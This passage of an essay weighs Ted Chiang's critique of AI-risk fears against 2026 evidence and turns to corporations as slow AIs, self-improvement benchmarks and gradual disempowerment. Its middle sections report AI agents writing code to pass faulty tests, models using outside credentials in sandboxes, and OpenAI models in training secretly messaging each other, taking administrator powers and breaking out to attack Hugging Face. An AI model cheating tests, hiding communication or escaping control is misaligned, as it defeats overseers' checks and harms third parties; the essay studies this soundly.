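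o3's rate of cheating also varied between sets of tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of the model's runs on one large set, and more than 43 times as often on a set where it could read the scoring code.

Other agents' behaviour can matter even more. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions and write code designed to pass the test. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the teammate's work.

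Agents cheated partly because the record showed them how, but that can't be the only reason. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat without saying whose it was, the number who cheated only rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Acceptance seems to have worked as permission. When lone agents were given a single sentence stating that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had neither that sentence nor a teammate's work to look at. Disapproval was a weak deterrent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Even when the record included a note that the test was faulty, 81% of agents on the same OpenAI model copied an accepted cheat, down from 95% without the note.

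Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is the closest result in these experiments to Chiang's idea of stepping back, and it shows that a capable machine can do so. But the other models were capable too, so capability alone doesn't produce this behavior. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain it, but also cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

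If insight came with intelligence, more capable models should cheat less. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports mixed results. Two comparisons found that more capable models generally cheat more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third comparison found the opposite. Mixed results are roughly what one would expect if ability and goals can vary separately.

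Rogero also describes an incident that resembles the strawberry story more closely. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system. They first used it to pass each other messages and later gained administrator powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the access, patched the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and they soon broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, along with several other victims. They were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. Gaining unauthorized powers to get a better test score is a real, small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

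Some newer figures are more reassuring. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment at a rate of 39%, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A developer can therefore release a stronger model that oversteps its limits much less often, which counts against the view that capability by itself makes a machine take whatever it can reach. However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

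None of these models is a strawberry maximiser. A maximiser pursues one quantity in every situation, and other agents matter to it only if they affect that quantity. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour when a teammate's work carried a different label. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Cheating can sometimes persist, though. In another experiment, agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem broke the rule on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Chiang was right to find the single-minded genius an odd picture of a thinking machine, but his reason, that such a clever mind would surely question what it was doing, has held up badly.

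### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Musk's strawberry picker becomes dangerous by redesigning itself. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. According to Scientific American, he reasoned that a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would create a smarter version, which would be even better at rewriting itself, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Chiang's 2017 essay mentions the redesigning only in passing. He returned to it in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in The New Yorker in March 2021. Olsen's summary, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says the article examines the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves.

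The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* highlights Chiang's comparison of the case for a self-improving machine with the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God alone. Anyone can define a machine that always knows how to build a smarter one, but the definition doesn't show that such a machine is possible. Chiang also asks how far anyone can optimise a system for generality, meaning for every situation at once, including ones it has never met. He accepts that some improvement is possible but doubts that it is limitless.

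Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, illustrate a limit on self-improvement. A good compiler can process its own source code and produce a faster copy of itself. But if the faster copy processes the same source code, it produces the same program again, so the gain comes only once.

Chiang does accept that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, mostly agrees and recalls the medieval image of standing on the shoulders of giants. Individuals invent very little from scratch, and they get further than their ancestors because they inherit better tools and ideas.

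Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI's speed would increase faster than the difficulty of improving it further. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a hypothetical AI that starts at 40 breakthroughs a year, or one about every nine days, and becomes 10% faster with each. The next two take 8.3 and 7.5 days, and at that rate an infinite series of breakthroughs would take only about 100 days. This assumes that each breakthrough is as easy as the last. If each is 10% harder than the last, the AI stays at one every nine days, and if each is 20% harder, it slows down. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly breakthroughs get harder. Chiang's argument gives a reason to expect them to get harder, but doesn't include an estimate of the rate.

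By 2026 researchers could measure part of the speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and the model was compared with the best human attempt at each. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

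Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the same measure. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. These results are hard to reconcile with the title of Chiang's 2021 essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", because designing experiments is central to making AI smarter, and a machine now does it better than experts on these problems.

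Some of the other results support Chiang's view better. Judged only by the quality of the final solutions, ignoring computing time, progress did not accelerate, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, which makes this weaker evidence for Chiang.

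The problems also came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though with so few problems that could be chance. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, which for a researcher is similar to asking whether one's course of action is a good idea.

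Faster experiments need not mean faster progress overall, and Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI has sped up its own work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quoted the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

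Both accounts can be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to keep a steady pace. A company also has reasons to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview about its products, so neither account settles how large the effect of that help is.

The process DeepMind describes is closer to Chiang's self-improving civilisation than to a program rewriting itself in isolation, except that AI now does some of the civilisation's research. Chiang's 2021 essay is therefore more useful for understanding how self-improvement happens than for predicting whether it will. In Musk's story the strawberry picker redesigns itself without human approval, but according to the October report, about 88% of code changes at DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

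## The comparison between AI and corporations from 2018 to 2026

In late December 2017, days after Chiang's essay appeared, the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". Stross (2017) had been working on the idea since 2010 and came across the essay halfway through writing his talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!* Chiang compares AI with corporations to explain why technologists fear AI, whereas Stross does so to predict what AI will do.

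Stross says that companies are artificial, that the law treats them as persons, and that they replace the people inside them much as a body replaces its cells. Their official goals vary. In his description, Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises the payload it puts into orbit. But a company without revenue goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one, so companies with very different goals all end up pursuing money. This argument applies instrumental convergence, which Chiang had left out, to companies.

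Stross then says that governments sometimes control these slow AIs well, as with the laws that require seat belts and crumple zones in cars. But regulators need people who understand an industry, and those people mostly come from the industry and may keep serving it. The law is also slow. Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expects software that changes faster than a company does to escape such controls even more easily.

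O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized the talk as "don't worry about AI", which is half right at best. Stross sees little sign of a human-like, self-directed machine, but he spends the last part of the talk on AI applications that he thinks will warp society more than the old corporations have: targeted propaganda, faked video, software tuned to be addictive, and apps that lead a mob to its victims. Boing Boing (2017) stressed instead that technology bosses project their fear of their own businesses onto computers. Stross calls Musk "mirror-blind", but his forecasts don't depend on that remark. He predicted, for example, that by 2027 nobody would be able to trust a video without a cryptographic signature from the camera, and a dated forecast like this can turn out wrong, unlike a diagnosis of projection.

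### A company that leaves out a harm

Suppose a company washes its strawberries and can either clean the dirty water or dump it in a river. The figures are imaginary.

| Plan | Profit with no rule | Damage downstream | Average profit with a 10% chance of a $30 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the water | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Dump it | $12 million | $30 million | $9 million |
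| Spend $1 million on getting the rule repealed, then dump | – | $30 million | $11 million, if the repeal succeeds |

Without a rule, dumping leaves the company $2 million better off than cleaning, although it costs the people downstream $30 million. Nobody at the company wishes them harm, but the figures the managers compare leave out the damage. Cleaning becomes the better plan if the chance that a court makes the company pay for the damage is above one in fifteen, for example one in ten.

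But now the company has a reason to lobby against the rule. If lobbying fails, it can still clean its water and earn $9 million, so lobbying is worth trying whenever it has a better than even chance of success. The strawberry picker had a similar reason to disable its off switch.

Salon (2026) carried an explanation of why investors won't be satisfied with a company that makes a steady $10 million a year. A share is a claim on future earnings, so its price falls steeply once growth stops. Suppose a share will earn $1 next year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect earnings to grow by 8% a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.08), or $50. If they expect no growth, it is worth 1/0.10, or $10. A company can therefore lose four fifths of its market value while its profit stays the same. This explains the appetite for growth that Chiang noticed in Silicon Valley without assuming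 that anyone is unable to imagine moderation.

The company described so far looks a lot like a maximiser, but it consists of people, any of whom can refuse, resign or contact a newspaper. It also grows only as fast as it can hire and train them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be copied using only computing power and works without getting tired. A court can act against a company's directors and bank account. Companies also die often. Stross says the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. He also concedes that real companies pursue several goals at once, including those of whoever is in charge.

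A commenter on the website MetaFilter, in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), objected that companies adapt to their customers and rivals, while a paperclip maximiser has an arbitrary goal unconnected to outside feedback. This is true of the maximiser's goal but not its behaviour, since a clever maximiser would pay close attention to its customers for as long as it needed them. A company stays responsive because other people keep enough power to hurt it.

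Most of these differences make a company easier to control than the machine in Musk's story. If societies struggle to restrain companies, which act slowly, need human staff and can be dissolved by a judge, that is a reason to worry more about AI. In one respect an AI is easier to control, because developers can retrain it and test it thousands of times before release, which nobody can do with a company.

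### Chiang's later versions

Chiang returned to the subject in 2021 on Ezra Klein's podcast. When Klein asked what was behind the worry that a superintelligent AI will kill everybody, Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and then talked mainly about jobs. He asked listeners to imagine a world run like Denmark, with health care and child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology, because much of people's fear of technology is that companies will use it to cut costs at their expense.

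This works well for unemployment, since someone in that world who loses a job to a machine still has health care and an income. It doesn't answer Klein's question, because a strawberry maximiser would cover Denmark in strawberry fields too. Chiang didn't argue that companies under less pressure would build AI more carefully, and Danish companies also have competitors. He could set aside the possibility of AI killing people because he expected software to advance slowly from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse and then a dog. AI that designs experiments more efficiently than human researchers has not developed in that order.

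Chiang gave the best version of his comparison in the May 2023 New Yorker essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" He now used "capitalism" to mean the growing concentration of wealth, and left open whether that concentration is intrinsic to capitalism. He suggested thinking of AI as a management consultancy. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, a post on the blog Kottke, quotes his example of Purdue Pharma, which used the consultancy McKinsey to work out how to "turbocharge" sales of the painkiller OxyContin during the opioid epidemic. Consultants also let managers do something harsh and say they were following expert advice. Chiang says companies already blame "the algorithm" in the same way, though they commissioned it themselves.

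Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) reproduces the passage containing the core of the argument. Chiang imagines an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood them. He says many AI researchers dream of such a machine, but it could still do as much harm as McKinsey. Building a kinder one wouldn't help, he argues, because most companies would prefer the AI that does more for shareholders. In the river example, if a manager asks for the highest profit, an obedient AI will recommend dumping, and an AI that refuses will lose the customer.

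Here Chiang is predicting a harm, whereas before he was explaining a fear. He bases the prediction on what companies reward and makes no claim about anyone's unconscious, so none of Alexander's objections to projection applies. The prediction also shows that "alignment" is ambiguous, since an AI can do exactly what its owner wants and still be a disaster for the other people it affects.

The weak point is the word "most". Companies prefer the ruthless AI only while they don't have to pay for the damage, and if courts reliably make them pay, the scrupulous AI becomes more profitable. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader called SDedalus also objected to dividing the world into capital and workers, since many workers own shares. That is a fair objection to the division, but it doesn't affect the prediction, because a worker with a pension fund can still be harmed by a polluted river.

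*Capitalism is the machine* (idiolect, 2024) quotes another passage, in which Chiang rejects the paperclip story and says the real doomsday scenario is AI-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class. Capitalism, he writes, "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". This is oddly close to Bostrom's argument. If an economic system with no mind resists being shut down because of what it rewards, it is hard to see why a capable AI with a goal could not do the same. Chiang may, however, mean the phrase as a metaphor for resistance by people protecting their investments.

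Chiang's remedy also became more forceful. In 2017 he appealed to companies to rethink. In the 2023 essay, as Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey* shows, he tells readers to become Luddites, by which he means people who care more about economic justice than about private wealth.

Chiang's latest statement is from October 2026, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* by the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026). Anders asked him about Ali Alkhatib's description of AI as an ideological project to move authority from individuals to central powers. Chiang found the description useful. He said it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital.

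One can test that, at least over time. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Electricity and computers did not lower it permanently, so Chiang needs a reason to think AI will. The obvious reason is that AI could do nearly all the mental work people now do. Yet he also suggested to Anders that writers could set stories around "how LLMs are crap", referring to the large language models behind today's chatbots. Bad software can give a manager an excuse for layoffs, which fits the McKinsey comparison, but it can't replace most workers for long. Chiang's low opinion of the technology therefore limits how much harm he can justifiably predict from it.

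### The OpenAI board and the off switch

Fear of AI and the pursuit of profit soon came together in one company, OpenAI. Microsoft invested $10 billion in it within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

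The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine used Chiang's strawberry passage in his first column on the affair. He wrote that the board may well have had literal fears of an AI apocalypse, but that the fears were also "a metaphor for Silicon Valley capitalism" (quoted in O'Reilly's *The big takeaways from the chaos at OpenAI*, 2023). In his reading, the directors saw a man too focused on market share and expansion and decided to stop him. Levine keeps both meanings, whereas Chiang in 2017 had replaced the literal danger with the metaphor. Levine also reverses the roles, since the fearful directors were trying to impose a limit on growth, which Chiang's fearful technologists can't imagine.

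The same passage reminded Mike Loukides, writing for O'Reilly, of a real strawberry farm in what is now Silicon Valley, which had belonged to the father of a friend from his student days. The father lost it when the authorities put him in an internment camp for Japanese people during the Second World War. A property investor ended up with the farm, and it became a parking lot. Loukides concludes that we fear AI will act as badly as humans have. His story suits Chiang's theme, but capitalism alone doesn't explain what went wrong, because the state took the farm from its owner before any investor profited.

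The board's attempt is also the nearest thing yet to an off switch on an AI company. According to a staff letter described in Levine's *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, the board told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". Levine agrees with the principle that if you have built an unsafe AI, you delete the code. He thinks only a board can do this, because the staff have too much at stake. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Nearly all of the roughly 750 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days.

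So OpenAI did resist its off switch, through its human staff, the group that restrains a company in other cases. The example is not clear-cut, because Levine would have bet that the staff were right about the technology, and he doubted that destroying OpenAI would prevent a rogue AI, since competitors would gladly hire everyone who worked there.

### Whom the extinction story pays

Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, concluded more bluntly from the affair that the big companies would override safety concerns whenever there was a new source of revenue. By September 2026 he was more worried about the effects of those concerns. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) says that the leaders of AI companies had encouraged weeks of talk about extinction, and that this story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalls that John McCarthy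 said in 1973 that he had coined the term "artificial intelligence" to get money for a summer study.

Chiang and Merchant are both suspicious of the industry, but Chiang's argument depends on its fear of AI being sincere, while Merchant's requires only that the fear be profitable. Chiang had argued that if the warnings were a ploy, Mark Zuckerberg would have been the loudest in giving them. That argument is now weaker. In 2017 the companies under suspicion sold advertising and had little to gain from frightening people about robots. In 2026 the people giving the warnings sell the product they warn about, and saying it might end the world makes it sound very valuable.

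One objection to Merchant's account is that a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity is asking for regulation, which few sellers do lightly. The account, like Chiang's, can explain why the story spreads but can't establish whether it is true.

### Handing over control by competition

Kulveit and colleagues treat the worries about AI and about corporations as one. In their scenario, companies, governments and cultural producers replace people with AI step by step, each for ordinary reasons, until humans can no longer influence what happens to them. No AI seizes power, and no single machine has to be superintelligent.

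They ask why the economy currently serves people fairly well. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The larger part, they argue, is that the economy depends on people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because many others earn money by growing, shipping and making it, and the buyer earns money from their own work. If human work were no longer needed, most people would lose their income, their power to strike and much of their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

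Competition can put AI in charge of most of a market even if no cautious manager ever changes their mind. Suppose one company in ten hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other nine, all the same size, keep humans in charge and grow by 3%. The first company has 29% of the market after 20 years and 61% after 40. The shift would probably happen faster, since investors are unlikely to wait that long. These growth rates are invented, and the argument fails if human oversight makes a company more successful, as it may while AI makes expensive mistakes.

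This takes Chiang's 2023 argument to its conclusion. The companies he describes also prefer the most profitable AI, but the only harms he considers are ruined workers and a ruined environment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst human institutions have needed living people to run them, and that this limit could disappear. They add that teaching each AI to obey its designers would not be enough, as Chiang argued about the obedient consultant.

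Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in this scenario hardly fight back. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. In their account, he says, feedback loops only ever make things worse, whereas history is full of resistance and sudden reversals. He prefers the image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He also expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval by itself, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank.

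He is right that the scenario has little politics in it. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is about timing. A strike works while the employer needs the strikers, so the resistance Jedlička expects could succeed early but fail once the jobs have gone. The people who build AI have the most leverage now.

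### Can technologists see moderation as a virtue?

In 2017 Chiang said they can't. Musk's record supports Chiang more than anything in the essay did. In 2017 Musk urged the American governors to make companies slow down. That same year he wanted OpenAI to become a for-profit company, and he left after failing to get majority ownership and full control, according to a timeline OpenAI published while it was fighting him in court. In March 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI.

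In an interview quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Musk says OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google did not take AI safety seriously enough. The commenter who quotes him thinks OpenAI intensified a race in which Google's DeepMind had had no real competition. Musk has now twice responded to a technology he called dangerous by helping to start a company that builds it. Chiang suspected as much when he wrote that such men object to ruthlessness only in other people.

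More charitably, a person who believes that someone will build the machine anyway may sincerely want the builder to be careful. Levine (2026), in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, thinks AI founders cling to control partly because all technology founders love it and partly because they believe they are making something dangerous. But anyone who trusts themselves can reason this way, and each person who acts on it adds another competitor to the race.

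Chiang's description fits other people in the industry poorly. In April 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic held back the general release of its model Mythos because of the model's hacking ability and gave it first to selected companies so they could prepare defences. In June it proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause in development. Dispatches considers this feeble compared with the danger described. Still, a company that delays a product gives up sales, and the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* plainly have the concept of moderation but say they lack a way to practise it alone. This problem of incentives fits Chiang's account of capitalism much better than his account of technologists.

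The calls have also revived the accusation of regulatory capture, which is that the leading companies want rules that keep rivals out. This accusation was already common in 2023, when a commentary on the site Today in the Markets reported that many in the industry believed OpenAI wanted governments to ban competition from open-source models. The writer thought that might be true, but also thought the people who said the technology was close and dangerous were sincere. The same person can want to keep rivals out and sincerely fear the technology, so asking about motives is not useful.

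A more useful question is which companies a given rule would burden most. A $50 million licence would cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, and a company with $50 million all of it. The licence would therefore protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, regardless of how much the leaders fear AI. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best models would restrict the leaders first and give the others time to catch up. An optional pause of the kind Anthropic proposed would have neither effect until somebody used it.
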